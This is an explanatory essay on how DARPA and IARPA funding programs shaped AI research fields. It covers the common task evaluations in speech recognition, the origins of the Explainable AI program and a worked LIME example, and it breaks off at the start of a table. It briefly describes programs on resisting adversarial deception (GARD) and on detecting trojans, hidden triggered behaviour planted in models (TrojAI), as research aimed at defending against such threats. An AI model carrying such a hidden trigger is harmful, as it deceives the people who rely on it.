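# How DARPA programs shaped AI research fields: explainable AI, assured autonomy, adversarial robustness and trojan detection

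## How a DARPA program works and what counts as a research field

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is the arm of the US Department of Defense that pays for research into new and risky technologies. The US government founded it as ARPA in February 1958, after the Soviet launch of Sputnik, to prevent further technological surprises. DARPA has no laboratories of its own and funds researchers in universities, companies and government laboratories. In a 2010 study reprinted in *The DARPA Model for Transformative Technologies* (Bonvillian, Van Atta and Windham, 2019), Erica Fuchs put the agency at little more than a hundred people with $3 billion to spend. The US intelligence agencies have a counterpart, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which in December 2007 absorbed an older research office modeled on DARPA.

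Both agencies work through programs. A program is a fixed-term research effort, usually about four years long, run by one manager towards a stated technical goal. Since 2016 the two agencies have run programs on explainable AI (systems whose decisions their users can understand), assured autonomy (evidence that machines that learn will behave safely), robustness against deception (resistance to inputs that an attacker has altered to fool a model) and AI trojans (hidden behaviour planted in a model and set off by a trigger). Researchers outside the programs now use much the same names for whole areas of study. The programs may have created those areas, or they may have paid for, steered or merely named work that was already under way. To tell which, we need to know how a program runs and agree on what counts as a field.

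### From an idea to a finished program

DARPA hires its program managers on rotation from industry and academia, so they arrive knowing the research community and stay for a limited time. In *Funding Breakthrough Research*, Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2019) identify the key elements of the "ARPA model" as administrative flexibility and the authority of program directors to design programs, select projects and manage them actively.

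The manager first needs a direction. Between 2006 and 2008, Fuchs held about fifty interviews with managers, professors and company staff in semiconductor research. The managers she studied visited military bases to learn what the services needed, called leading scientists together to brainstorm, and kept asking researchers what they were working on. One manager told her how he began funding silicon-germanium, a material for faster chips. Jason Woo of UCLA showed him a plot of an electrical property of the material against its germanium content, with two data points. The manager answered that two points did not make a program and that he needed a third. Woo faxed a new chart the next day and got a small grant. The manager also telephoned Bernard Meyerson at IBM, learned that IBM had been looking at the same effect, and gave the company about $2 million.

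Once there are enough such leads, the manager writes a solicitation (formally a broad agency announcement), a public document that states the problem and invites proposals. For *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, an AI program managed by Hava Siegelmann, DARPA briefed interested teams at a "Proposers Day" on 6 February 2019, published the solicitation on 12 February and took full proposals until 11 April. It divided the work into two technical areas. It expected to make several awards in the first, which covered theory and defences, and one in the second, which covered the framework for testing them. It also excluded some work, including defences that addressed only one specific attack and anything that would mainly yield "evolutionary improvements to current practices".

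Teams that win awards to do the research are called performers. A separate evaluation team designs and runs the tests. In GARD, DARPA barred any organisation selected for the defence work from also doing the evaluation work, so that none would evaluate its own research. IARPA made a similar split in *TrojAI*, a trojan-detection program that opened for proposals the same year as GARD. It had four prime performers and four testing partners, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology and Sandia National Laboratories. Shared tests of this kind have a longer history in speech and language research.

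Performers then work through phases. GARD's 48 months were divided into one phase of 12 months and two of 18, and its tests were meant to get harder, moving from ordinary colour images in the first phase to images with depth or infrared channels in the later ones. The importance of each phase has varied with the agency's director. George Heilmeier, director from 1975, required every proposal to answer six questions, half of them about how to measure progress. Under Tony Tether, from 2001, DARPA tied funds to "go/no-go" reviews, typically after six to nine months, at which a team had to show a result agreed in advance. Fuchs gives the example of a program on optical links inside computer chips, which had a first phase of nine months and a second of two years. One performer, Sun Microsystems, received a five-year contract worth $44 million. That work involved fabricating devices, so the sum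 is a poor guide to the cost of a program on algorithms.

Performers must also present their work to each other at workshops. This matters because, according to earlier findings cited by Fuchs, star scientists guard their early results and collaborate mostly inside their own institutions. Silicon-germanium researchers who had never published or patented together had to explain their work to one another as a condition of their funding.

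DARPA's funding is meant to be temporary. Managers told Fuchs that DARPA was never the "sustaining piece" of a technology and that the turning point came when a company such as IBM invested its own funds. A program's lasting results therefore have to be kept outside the program. Those IARPA lists for TrojAI are datasets, documentation, a public leaderboard and a final report.

Most of this picture rests on Fuchs's study of four technologies in one DARPA office. Two of the technologies had already reached production lines, and many of the people she interviewed had either given out the money or received it. The study is good evidence of what managers do, but much weaker evidence of how often they succeed, and it doesn't directly address AI.

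### Four things a program can do

A program has the least effect when it pays for work that would have gone ahead anyway. IBM's silicon-germanium research may be an example, since Meyerson's group was working on the problem before DARPA called. A DARPA manager told Fuchs that the agency's money was still "the validation for IBM to spend their own money". That may well be true, but he was judging the value of his own funding.

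A program can also redirect researchers. According to DARPA, most work on deceiving machine-learning systems before GARD concerned still images, and far less concerned audio. DARPA required every defence team it funded to work on audio or video as well, so groups that would have preferred to study only images had to widen their research. Managers can also shape collaboration indirectly. One told Fuchs that he never instructed two groups to work together, but wrote the solicitation so that they would choose to.

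A program's title also gives scattered projects a shared label, as DARPA's Explainable AI program did for work on explaining what models do. Naming existing work takes little effort but can have large effects, and there is a separate literature on the subject.

To say that a program created a field is a much larger claim. It means that researchers who would otherwise have stayed apart, or worked on something else, now form a lasting group with common problems. The closest example in Fuchs's material is a meeting in the mid-1990s, where a manager gathered several eminent scientists to discuss carbon nanotubes. Fuchs found no record of earlier intellectual ties among them, but a good discussion is not enough to establish a field.

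How much a program can shape a field depends on how much research exists when it starts. In the 2019 GARD solicitation, DARPA called adversarial AI "relatively young" but counted dozens of published attacks and defences, so GARD could at most redirect that field. IARPA described research on trojans as still in a "nascent stage", so it is at least possible that its program created that field.

### Who makes a field: managers, researchers or names

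Sociologists have asked the same question about science in general. Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A General Theory of Scientific/Intellectual Movements*, treat organised movements as a central way that knowledge changes. Frickel explains the theory in an interview, *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014). A movement has a more or less coherent program for changing how people in some area do research. The program is contentious because its success would shift attention, posts and money from some people to others. Four conditions favour a movement: high-status researchers are dissatisfied with the prevailing approach; the movement has access to resources such as funding and jobs; its members have places to meet possible recruits over a long period; and they frame their ideas in terms that matter to others in the field.

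On this theory, a funding agency supplies one of the four conditions. It can also help with meeting places, through workshops, and with framing, through the solicitation, but the complaint has to come from the researchers. Frickel told Muehlhauser that case studies, the usual evidence in this area, reveal little about the wider forces at work, and that he wanted explicitly comparative research. His warning applies to DARPA because its best-known cases, such as the internet, are famous for having worked.

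Rip and Voß (2013), in *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology*, give more weight to the label. An umbrella term is a name that covers a variety of research and ties it to some public concern. Scientists use it to package requests for support, policymakers use it to justify budgets, and at some point supply and demand "clinch". Their main case is nanotechnology. The word dates from 1974, but in the 1990s many scientists in the area were content to call their work materials science or supramolecular chemistry. In early 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative. Institutes put the word into their names, governments abroad began to compare their spending, and scientists used the word in their proposals. Publishers had launched 18 journals on the subject by 1998 and 165 by 2010, when 142 were still appearing.

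The initiative built on earlier efforts. Mihail Roco, the US National Science Foundation's adviser on nanotechnology, had brought scattered projects together at a meeting in 1997, and institutes were already being renamed. Official terms do not always become established. In research on sustainability, "global change research", "earth system science" and "sustainability science" were still competing when Rip and Voß wrote, and no single decisive event had established any of them.

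These authors disagree about what a manager contributes. Fuchs gives managers the most active role, saying they "re-architect social networks" by connecting researchers who had little or no contact and building communities out of them. In *Cloning DARPA Successfully*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, she calls this approach "bottom-up governance", as opposed to officials choosing winners. Azoulay and colleagues, including Fuchs, emphasise the director's authority to design and select, which is a more top-down power. Frickel and Gross see the researchers themselves as the organisers. Rip and Voß see both funders and researchers taking the initiative, and their example of Roco, a funder with close ties to the scientists, looks much like a DARPA manager.

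Fuchs's own interviews suggest that program managers connect people and ideas more than they create them. The researchers consistently told her that the ideas were theirs. One manager said he would not have proposed a program unless researchers had ideas for meeting the challenge. Fuchs reconciles the two accounts by placing the manager at the centre of the network, where ideas arrive from people who do not know of each other. That seems right, but it means that the people and ideas are there before the manager links them. One has to check case by case whether those links outlast the contracts.

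### Five tests of a field

A research field, for this purpose, is a body of researchers who share a name, problems, meeting places and standards of evidence, and who carry on without the original money. Each part of that definition leaves traces that an outsider can look for:

1. People who never received program money use the name for their own work.
2. The name has its own venues, such as journals, workshops or conference tracks, and researchers describe themselves as members.
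3. Those researchers share a set of problems and broadly agree on what evidence would count as solving one.
4. There are surveys, courses or textbooks on the subject, so that a newcomer can learn it without joining a funded team.
5. The work continues after the program ends.

The first test is the easiest to pass for bad reasons. Rip and Voß describe a grey zone in sustainability research between dedicated work and existing projects relabelled purely to qualify for funds. Funding from other sources is also less independent of DARPA than it looks. A professor told Fuchs that National Science Foundation support tends to arrive in a "second wave", after a DARPA award has made an idea respectable. A paper that DARPA did not fund may therefore still owe its start to an earlier DARPA grant.

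A label can do well on some tests and badly on others. Nanotechnology clearly passes the second, since it has its own journals and institutes, but the third is doubtful because it covers such different kinds of research that the European Commission began using the plural. Rip and Voß expect that an umbrella term may disappear while the institutes and working relationships that formed under it survive. A name can also stay popular but be applied to work that has little to do with the original problem, so the name and the work need to be checked separately.

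Passing all five tests would show that a field exists, but not that a program caused it. To show that, one has to ask what would have happened without the program. This is hard to answer because managers look for themes that are already emerging among good researchers, and such themes tend to grow with or without DARPA. One would therefore expect papers to increase after a program starts whether the program built the field or the manager picked a theme that would have grown anyway.

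Nobody can observe how a field would have developed without the program, but it helps to look at how fast the work was growing before the solicitation, at similar topics that no agency took up, and at programs whose names never caught on. Nanotechnology offers a rough comparison. The UK launched a National Initiative on Nanotechnology in 1986, fourteen years before the American initiative that used the same word. According to Rip and Voß, the UK initiative failed to interest industry, and apart from two small activities little happened there until the end of the 1990s. Government backing and a good name were evidently not enough in 1986. The American initiative had far more political support and followed another decade of nanoscale science, so we can't tell from this comparison which of the two made the difference.

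## Shared tests in speech and language research from the 1970s to the 1990s

DARPA has twice started large research programs on speech recognition. The first ran from 1971 to 1976 and had no immediate successor. The second began in the mid-1980s and led to decades of work on speech and language. Carnegie Mellon University, SRI, MIT and the company Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN) took part in both. A major difference between the two programs was how DARPA tested the results. Computers also improved greatly in between, so comparing the programs can't isolate the effect of testing, but it comes closer to doing so than comparing the British and American nanotechnology initiatives.

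### John Pierce and the loss of funding

John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, was the most influential sceptic about language technology in the 1960s. He chaired the National Academy of Sciences' Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which reviewed machine translation. In a statement for the committee, Pierce (1965) defined machine translation as turning machine-readable text in one language into useful text in another without human translators or editors. He wrote that nobody had yet translated general scientific text by machine in this sense, and that he saw no immediate prospect of it.

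According to Hutchins (1996) in *ALPAC*, the committee's November 1966 report ended substantial US funding for machine translation for about twenty years and made an interest in the subject almost shameful. Some of the decline may have come earlier, since Nelson (1967), writing in *Science* soon after the report, found projects at only a few American institutions. The report still recommended research on understanding language itself and on machine aids for human translators (ALPAC, 1966).

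Pierce then criticised speech recognition research in a 1969 letter to the Journal of the Acoustical Society of America. The linguist Mark Liberman quotes the letter at length in *Fred Jelinek* (2010), an obituary of the head of IBM's speech research. Pierce argued that a machine that could take dictation from anyone would need something like a native speaker's knowledge of the language. He also accused researchers of attracting money through glamour and deceit, and of learning nothing from their failures. In his account, the typical researcher builds an elaborate system that does very little or "flops in an obscure way", which makes the work "an experience, not an experiment". Liberman thinks the letter did even more damage than the report. Outside IBM, most American groups either retreated to small problems, such as recognising isolated words from a single speaker, or stayed out of the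 field.

As a funding agency, DARPA could address the complaint that researchers learned nothing from one system to the next, even though it could not quickly supply the missing science of language. Its first attempt only partly succeeded.

### The Speech Understanding Research program

In 1971 Lawrence Roberts, who ran DARPA's computing office, started the Speech Understanding Research program against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), he wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisory board, which included the AI pioneer Allen Newell, called instead for 1,000 words, a quiet room, a limited number of speakers and a restricted subject. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to follow them with five more.

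Raj Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* describes the targets and how his group at Carnegie Mellon tried to meet them. The system had to accept connected speech, with words run together as in ordinary talk. Its semantic error rate, the share of utterances whose meaning it got wrong, had to be below 10%. It had to use about 300 million computer instructions per second of speech and be working within five years.

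Carnegie Mellon built a series of systems that it expected to throw away. Hearsay-I, demonstrated in June 1972, got 69% of sentences wrong on average over a wide range of tasks. Dragon, from April 1974, lowered the error rate to 51% but ran five to ten times more slowly. The group then combined features of both in Harpy, which it demonstrated in September 1976. On a document-retrieval task with a vocabulary of 1,011 words, Harpy had a word error rate of 3% and a semantic error rate of 5%, and it ran about ten times faster than the target required. Reddy called the program one of the few cases in AI where a five-year prediction came true on time and within budget.

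DARPA did not fund the program's second five years. The National Research Council attributes this to a dispute over the tests, which had not been fully specified when the program began. Some researchers, including research managers at DARPA, believed the program had missed its objectives. SRI and the Systems Development Corporation had built a joint system that was never tested.

Reddy's own figures suggest that an error target of "less than 10%" meant little until everyone had agreed on the grammar, the speakers and the recordings. His group tested Hearsay-II, its other late system, on about 100 utterances from the training data, which usually gives a lower error rate than new data would. Hearsay-II had a semantic error rate of 16% with the simple grammar that Harpy used, and 26% with a more complex one, though elsewhere in the paper Reddy describes its accuracy as similar to Harpy's. Harpy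 got 2% of words wrong when recognising spoken digits, but 7% when the group stopped tuning it to each speaker, and as much as 11% over the telephone.

The dispute also drew attention away from Dragon, whose statistical method mattered more in the long run. James Baker built Dragon as a graduate student using a hidden Markov model, which assigns probabilities to the sequences of sounds and words that could have produced a recording and picks the most likely one. Harpy, the system that met DARPA's targets, kept Dragon's network of possible utterances but dropped its transition probabilities, which were part of the method that later took over the field. Baker and his wife Janet, who had worked on the same approach, went to IBM and later founded Dragon Systems. In 1999 the National Research Council traced the leading commercial speech program directly to their work at Carnegie Mellon.

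### The tests of the 1980s

DARPA returned to large-scale speech recognition research in 1984, as part of a wider computing initiative, and this time its managers and the funded researchers agreed on the evaluation methods in advance. Accounts differ on who came up with the new tests. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history of AI based on 45 interviews and archives, credits a DARPA manager, Allen Sears, with proposing them in 1985. Charles Wayne, who had just moved to DARPA from the National Security Agency, then organised the first competition in 1987. Liberman credits Wayne but traces the approach to Fred Jelinek's group at IBM, which from 1972 had compared algorithms using fixed training and test material and an automatic score. On this account, DARPA adopted one laboratory's practice as the rule for competition between laboratories.

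Funding politics mattered at least as much as the science. In *Emerging trends*, a tribute to Wayne, Kenneth Church (2017) writes that no other sort of program could have won funding at the time, at least in America. An abstract from the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011) describes the tests as originally "an attempt to ensure against fraud".

The arrangement became known as the common task method, and it ran in a cycle:

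1. DARPA defined a task narrowly enough to score, such as transcribing sentences read aloud, and every team received the same training data.
2. The evaluators kept a separate set of recordings hidden until the test. This was the sequestered test set, and no team could tune its system to it.
3. The National Bureau of Standards, renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988, scored every team's output by the same automatic measure.
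4. The teams met to compare results, and each had to explain its methods to DARPA and to the other teams.

Slides in the Linguistic Data Consortium's *Language resources, intelligence, and community* (2018) match these steps to Pierce's complaints. Neutral scoring on shared data protected DARPA against glamour and deceit. Requiring teams to disclose their methods ensured that the others learned something from each result, including the poor ones.

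For speech, the measure was the word error rate. A scoring program lines up the system's transcript with a correct one, the reference, and counts three kinds of mistake: substitutions (a wrong word in place of the right one), deletions (a missing word) and insertions (an extra word). The rate is

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference

If a system makes 5 substitutions, 3 deletions and 2 insertions on a 100-word reference transcript, its word error rate is (5 + 3 + 2) / 100, or 10%. Because insertions count, a very bad system can score above 100%.

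Word error rate is a crude measure because it counts every word error equally. If a traveller says "do not book the early flight", dropping "not" counts as one error, the same as dropping "the". The semantic error rate of the 1970s came closer to measuring what users care about, but someone had to judge in each case whether the system had understood. Any team could compute word error rate as often as it liked, and no one could dispute the calculation.

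In the 1987 competition, a rule-based system from Reddy's group faced a hidden Markov model from BBN. According to Koch and Peterson, the statistical system won narrowly, to everyone's surprise. DARPA invited five more teams the next year, and the statistical approach won decisively. John Makhoul, who helped build the BBN system, told Koch and Peterson that linguists had previously derided such models as "dumb engineering". The two competitions largely settled years of argument about the statistical approach.

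### From speech to text, and beyond DARPA's contractors

DARPA used shared tests for other language problems too. In the Message Understanding Conferences, which began in 1987, systems read naval messages and later news stories, and filled in forms stating who had done what to whom. In the air-travel task of the early 1990s, people asked for flights in their own words, and the system had to find the answer in a database. NIST began the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) in 1992 with DARPA's support to test how well systems could find relevant documents in large collections.

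TREC also produced an unusually good measurement of progress. Scores from different years are hard to compare because each year's test may be easier or harder than the last. A group at Cornell University avoided this problem by keeping each year's version of its search system and running the old versions on the new tests. From those results, NIST concluded that retrieval had become roughly twice as effective in the first six years. The comparison covers only one group's system, but that group was among the stronger entrants. The comparison also held the test constant, which the 1970s program never did.

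All of these tasks needed data, which cost more than any single group wanted to pay. In 1989 IBM donated the aligned English and French records of the Canadian parliament that it had used to train its translation systems to a collection run by the Association for Computational Linguistics. In 1992 DARPA paid to set up the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania, with Liberman as director, to collect and distribute recordings and texts. Cieri, Fiumara and colleagues (2020) reported that the consortium had released 96 new collections since 2018 and was still supporting several common task programs. This is a strong result if a program is judged by whether its work continues after it ends.

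The National Research Council lists AT&T, the University of Cambridge and the French laboratory LIMSI among the outside groups that entered the annual speech evaluations alongside DARPA's contractors. Liberman adds that speech and language researchers came to take the method for granted and used it even when no funder required it. Bell Laboratories had studied speech recognition since the 1950s, so DARPA did not create the field, but it made a lasting change in what researchers accepted as evidence.

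The extent of DARPA's influence beyond speech and language is less certain. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) credits the agency's authority and money with making the common task a norm across AI research. But machine learning also had its own source of shared tests. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes how David Aha, a graduate student, put a collection of datasets online for anyone to use, and how researchers began ranking their algorithms by performance on them. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* dates the first benchmarks (shared tests that anyone can run) to the late 1950s. The practice might well have spread through machine learning without DARPA, though probably more slowly. That is harder to believe of speech and language, where funding had almost disappeared.

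### Whether shared tests narrow a field

The main participants have argued in favour of shared tests. Liberman says that well-defined tasks with ready-made data made it easier for new groups to start, that the tests gave researchers shared goals and assumptions, and that steadily improving scores let DARPA's managers defend their budgets for decades before there was a successful product. He believes that speech recognition and machine translation became usable through a great many small gains, without a major breakthrough. The statistician David Donoho goes further, calling the common task framework, together with a culture of prediction, the "secret sauce" of machine learning.

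Wayne and Liberman jointly credited DARPA's method with producing the core technologies, in an article previewed by AAAI, the main professional society for AI. They were partly judging their own work, since Wayne ran the evaluations and Liberman directed the data centre that DARPA's program created. In the preview, they also credit growing datasets and faster computers, and no one has separated the effect of the tests from the effect of the hardware. There is better evidence for the narrower claim that the tests made the research fundable, since the earlier program had lost its funding in a dispute about testing.

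An early criticism came from the National Research Council, which observed in 1999 that every participant quickly adopted whichever technique had scored best, and that this may have narrowed the range of approaches. It is difficult to prevent this without also slowing the spread of good ideas, because participants dropped less successful approaches when they switched to the best one.

Koch and Peterson extend the criticism to AI in general. They argue that shared tests replaced the many values by which scientists usually judge work, such as explanatory power, simplicity and efficiency, with predictive accuracy alone. The safest way to publish is then to improve the best existing system slightly. They call the resulting dependence on deep learning, the training of ever larger neural networks, an "epistemic monoculture" because the field, like a farm that grows a single crop, is very productive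 but has little else to fall back on. They think the field gave up explainability, among other values, since a large network is much harder to inspect than the decision trees that were popular in the 1980s.

Their quantitative evidence comes from 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018 at 14 leading AI venues. They searched the papers for five approaches to machine learning and estimated how often new work on each appeared. Work on deep learning rose steeply from 2013, while work on the other four stayed roughly level, which was a relative decline in a fast-growing field.

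DARPA's tests began in 1987, but several families of methods flourished side by side for some 25 years afterwards, which complicates the argument that shared tests led to a monoculture. Koch and Peterson explain the delay by the continued influence of peer review and theory, and by computers too weak to let any one approach pull ahead. A later version of their work, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, attributes the monoculture to a "symbiosis" in which the tests rewarded accuracy, large networks were unusually accurate, and the networks' opacity made it harder to judge them in any other way. This explanation seems closer to the truth, and it implies that a shared test need not produce a monoculture, at least while other standards of judgement still carry weight.

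The historian Xiaochang Li argues that speech research began to narrow earlier, in the 1970s. IBM's speech group, in her account, set aside the question of how people understand speech and treated recognition as a statistical problem that required ever more data. If she is right, DARPA's tests spread a change that had begun at IBM.

Researchers were not open-minded before the tests either. In *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, Church and Liberman (2021) describe repeated swings of fashion, from information theory to formal grammar and logic and back to statistics. When Liberman suggested in the late 1970s that a student at MIT add probabilities to his grammar, the student quoted one of his professors, "If you need to count higher than one, you've made a mistake." The first effect of the tests was to revive the statistical approach, which leading researchers had dismissed.

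Scores may also be a poor guide to which method is better. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that machine learning should judge work by its ideas, cites findings that the ranking of methods often depends on which test set researchers use, and that random variation between training runs can be larger than the reported gains. On the other hand, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* points out that the field advanced even though researchers broke the statistical rule that test data should stay locked away and put theirs on the internet. It says benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". That is a fair point about accuracy on the tasks tested, but it doesn't address qualities that no one scored.

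### What later programs could copy

A program can adopt some parts of the common task method without the others. A neutral scorer is the easiest part to copy, because it requires only an organisation with no stake in the result. Shared data and open entry cost more, but they matter most if the aim is to build a field, because they let researchers take part without being paid by the program. A program that shares its data only with its own contractors may produce good research without creating a lasting research community.

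Automatic scoring is much harder to transfer to other fields. Word error rate works because people can agree on what a speaker said. TrojAI, which kept hidden test sets, could also score against known answers because its evaluators had put the trojans in the models themselves. There is no such reference answer for explanations, because what makes one good depends on who is asking and why, and DARPA's Explainable AI program dropped the common problems it had originally planned. Without a reference answer, a program manager can still ask for measurements, but has to choose between a score that is easy to compute and one that captures the original goal.

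A fixed test also depends on the problem staying the same. People do not change how they speak to defeat a particular recogniser. But an attacker who knows how a defence works will change the attack, so a defence that does well against last year's attacks may fail against new ones.

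## How the Explainable AI program defined its problem and chose its name

DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program had to define its problem as well as fund research on it. It had no agreed goal to build on, unlike DARPA's evaluations of speech recognisers, which began long after researchers had agreed on what a recogniser should do. DARPA published its definition in August 2016 and took much of it, including the name, from earlier research.

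### From the first idea to the first contracts

*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program: A Retrospective* (Applied AI Letters, 2021), by Eric Vorm, Jennifer Wang, Matt Turek and the program's creator, David Gunning, dates the first plans to 2015. Deep learning had made rapid progress since a breakthrough in image recognition in 2012, but people could not easily find out why a network had given a particular answer. DARPA spent a year surveying researchers and comparing possible strategies.

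DARPA published its solicitation, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), on 10 August 2016 and accepted full proposals until 1 November. At a briefing on 11 August, Gunning told applicants to expect eight to twelve development teams, each costing $800,000 to $2 million a year (Gunning, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, 2016).

Work began in May 2017 with eleven such teams, which at those rates would have cost between $9 million and $22 million a year. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator. DARPA planned for the development teams to spend 18 months on test problems they chose themselves and 30 months on common problems set by the evaluator, but it later dropped the common problems.

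### What the name already meant

Explanation was a familiar topic in AI by the 1980s, when many researchers worked on expert systems, programs that apply rules written with specialists' help. One of the best known, Mycin, diagnosed illnesses and suggested treatments. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) reports that developers of such systems realised early that doctors would not accept a diagnosis on faith, so they made the systems show how they had reached it. This was fairly easy, because every conclusion followed from rules that a person had written. Gunning counted Mycin among DARPA's contributions to AI in his talk *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Research at DARPA*.

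The 2004 paper also used the phrase "Explainable AI" and the abbreviation XAI. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021) credit it with the first use of the abbreviation in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of more than fifty earlier surveys. The 2004 paper was about Full Spectrum Command, a computer game that the US Army commissioned to train officers to lead a company of about 120 soldiers. The player gave orders to platoons, and the software broke each order into smaller tasks. An order to clear a building became one task for the squad guarding the perimeter and another for the soldiers going in, who then received tasks for each floor and room. Individual soldiers also reacted to events on their own, for instance by taking cover.

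So many steps separated an order from a soldier's behaviour that players might conclude their orders made no difference, or blame the software for their own mistakes. Van Lent and colleagues therefore let the player replay the mission afterwards, click on any soldier and choose from a menu of questions about what that soldier's platoon was doing. The same group at the University of Southern California kept the name for later work, including a tutoring tool that Lane, Core and colleagues describe in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Training and Tutoring*.

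DARPA cited the 2004 paper in its solicitation. It did not invent the name or claim to have done so, but it applied the name to a harder problem. The game could explain a soldier's behaviour because programmers had written out the hierarchy of tasks, but a neural network contains no such hierarchy. DARPA argued that the older systems had been explainable but too expensive to build and too brittle for the real world, and that the newer ones worked better but were opaque. *Asking Why in AI*, an article on the same history, also describes the recent interest in explainability as "reviving an area of research dating back to the 1970s".

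### Why "explainable" and not "interpretable"

In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), Gunning and Aha listed "interpretable", "comprehensible" and "transparent" as alternatives to "explainable". They wrote that "explainable" reflected DARPA's aim of making systems easier for people to understand through effective explanations, as well as the team's interest in the psychology of explanation, which social scientists had already studied extensively. They published this reasoning nearly three years after the 2016 solicitation, so it may be tidier than the original discussion, but it fits what DARPA asked for at the time.

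The terms "interpretable" and "explainable" point to different kinds of research. A model is interpretable if someone who examines it can follow how it works. Whether an explanation succeeds depends partly on the person receiving it. A short equation may be perfectly interpretable to a statistician and still explain nothing to an intelligence analyst who has to act on its output.

DARPA's solicitation targeted an "end user" who depends on a system's decisions, recommendations or actions. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) specified that this user would be an expert in the subject matter but not in machine learning. Teams did not have to adapt explanations to users with different levels of knowledge. An explanation had to give an understandable rationale for the decision, but it did not have to persuade the user that it was correct. Every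 development team had to combine a machine learning group with a human-computer interaction group, and DARPA said it would weigh the two parts of the work equally.

Helping engineers inspect a model to find and fix its faults was a minor part of this plan. Gunning proposed to judge explanations by whether users were satisfied, understood the system, trusted it appropriately and did their tasks better. Helping users identify and correct the system's errors counted only as "extra credit", and the solicitation described that ability as beyond most machine learning techniques of the time.

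The program still funded research useful to engineers, such as network dissection, an MIT method that identifies which visual concepts the individual units of an image-recognition network respond to. Much of this research could equally have been called interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its outputs, whether or not anyone explains them to a user.

DARPA's choice of name did not settle the field's vocabulary. In *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018) found general agreement that AI systems should be explainable or interpretable, but no agreement on what either word meant. They attributed this to several communities having different interests in the subject. If they are right, DARPA's definition had funding behind it but was only one community's answer.

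### Three ways to make a model explainable

DARPA offered three strategies as examples, which it called deep explanation, interpretable models and model induction. It told applicants they could combine these or propose something else.

Deep explanation means changing a deep neural network, or adding to it, so that it produces explanations as well as answers. One method that DARPA cited trains a second network, similar to those that caption photographs, to justify the first network's output. In an example from Gunning's slides, a sentence identifies a photographed bird as a downy woodpecker by its black and white colouring and the red spot on its crown. A user can check this against the photograph, but the second network learns to write sentences that suit the picture and the answer, so the red spot may not be what led the first network to its decision.

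Researchers avoid the problem by training an interpretable model, one whose workings people can follow from the start. DARPA's examples included Bayesian rule lists, which Letham, Rudin, McCormick and Madigan (2015) used to predict strokes. Such a model is a short series of rules applied in order. An invented example might be: if the patient has had a stroke before, the risk is 30%; otherwise, if the patient is over 75, it is 12%; otherwise, it is 3%. Because the list is both the model and its explanation, the two cannot disagree. "Bayesian" refers to the method for choosing among possible lists, which favours short ones that fit the data.

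Model induction leaves the original model alone and treats it as a black box. Researchers feed it inputs, observe the outputs and build a simpler model that behaves similarly. DARPA's example was LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016. The abbreviation stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". "Local" means that LIME explains one decision at a time, and "model-agnostic" that it works with any kind of model. Suppose that a spam filter gives an email a 90% probability of being spam and the user wants to know why. LIME proceeds as follows:

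1. It divides the input into parts that a person can recognise. For an email these are words, and for a photograph they are patches of the image.
2. It makes many altered copies of the email, each with a random selection of words deleted.
3. It runs every copy through the filter and records the new probability.
4. It gives each copy a weight, so that copies close to the original email count for more.
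5. It fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few words, to the filter's answers.
6. It shows the user the words with the largest weights.

In the fifth step, LIME looks for the simple model g that makes the following total as small as possible, where f is the filter and z stands for each altered copy:

total = sum over all copies of [closeness of z × (f(z) − g(z))²] + penalty for the complexity of g

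The squared term measures how far the simple model's answer is from the filter's. The penalty keeps the explanation short, because a sum of 500 words would be too long to be useful.

Suppose the filter's probability falls from 0.90 to 0.60 without the word "free", to 0.50 without "prize", and to 0.20 without both, and no other word matters. The simple model is then 0.20, plus 0.30 if "free" is present, plus 0.40 if "prize" is present. LIME would rank "prize" as the largest contributor to the decision, followed by "free".

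The numbers in this example fit perfectly, but real models are seldom so simple. If "free" raised the probability only in emails that also contained "prize", a weighted sum of single words could not represent that. The weights can also change with the random choice of copies and the definition of closeness. LIME describes only how the filter behaves around one email, so the same word might have little effect in another.

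Researchers had published examples of all three strategies before DARPA funded any team, and DARPA presented the strategies as "promising directions" in recent research. DARPA made a smaller but lasting contribution by sorting them under three headings. Schwalbe and Finzel, whose research German ministries helped fund, included all three headings among the basic definitions in their 2021 survey.

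### Two challenge areas and eleven teams

DARPA asked teams to work on data analytics, autonomy or both. In data analytics, a system sorts through large amounts of video, images and other data and recommends items to an intelligence analyst, who decides which to pursue. These systems often raise false alarms, and a good explanation should help the analyst recognise them. In autonomy, a system learns by trial and error to carry out missions, such as flying a simulated drone. The operator then reviews what it did and decides which missions to give it next. DARPA wanted explanations of high-level decisions, such as the choice of a route, and had little interest in how the system controlled its motors. The operator's review closely resembles the one in the Army's training game.

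Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a progress briefing from November of that year, listed the teams and their plans:

| Lead organisation | Area | Planned approach |
|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | Both | Deep networks with explanations that take the user's beliefs into account |
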